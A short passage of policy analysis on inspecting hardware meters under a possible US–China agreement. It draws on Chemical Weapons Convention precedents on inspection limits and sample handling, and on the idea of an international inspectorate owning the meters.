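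The United States has also limited what international inspectors may do on its territory. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for binding private companies to a treaty. The same law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The Senate approved the convention in 1997 on the condition that no sample collected in the United States leave the country for analysis. A similar condition on meters would prevent Chinese inspectors from taking a suspect device home, and China could then impose the same condition on American inspectors.

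An international inspectorate could own the meters, so neither country would have to accept its rival's equipment. Both countries would still want to examine the design and take some units apart, and a Chinese or American engineer might have built the parts. But an American company would probably find it easier to admit an international inspector than a Chinese one, and the United States already lets IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors into some of its facilities.
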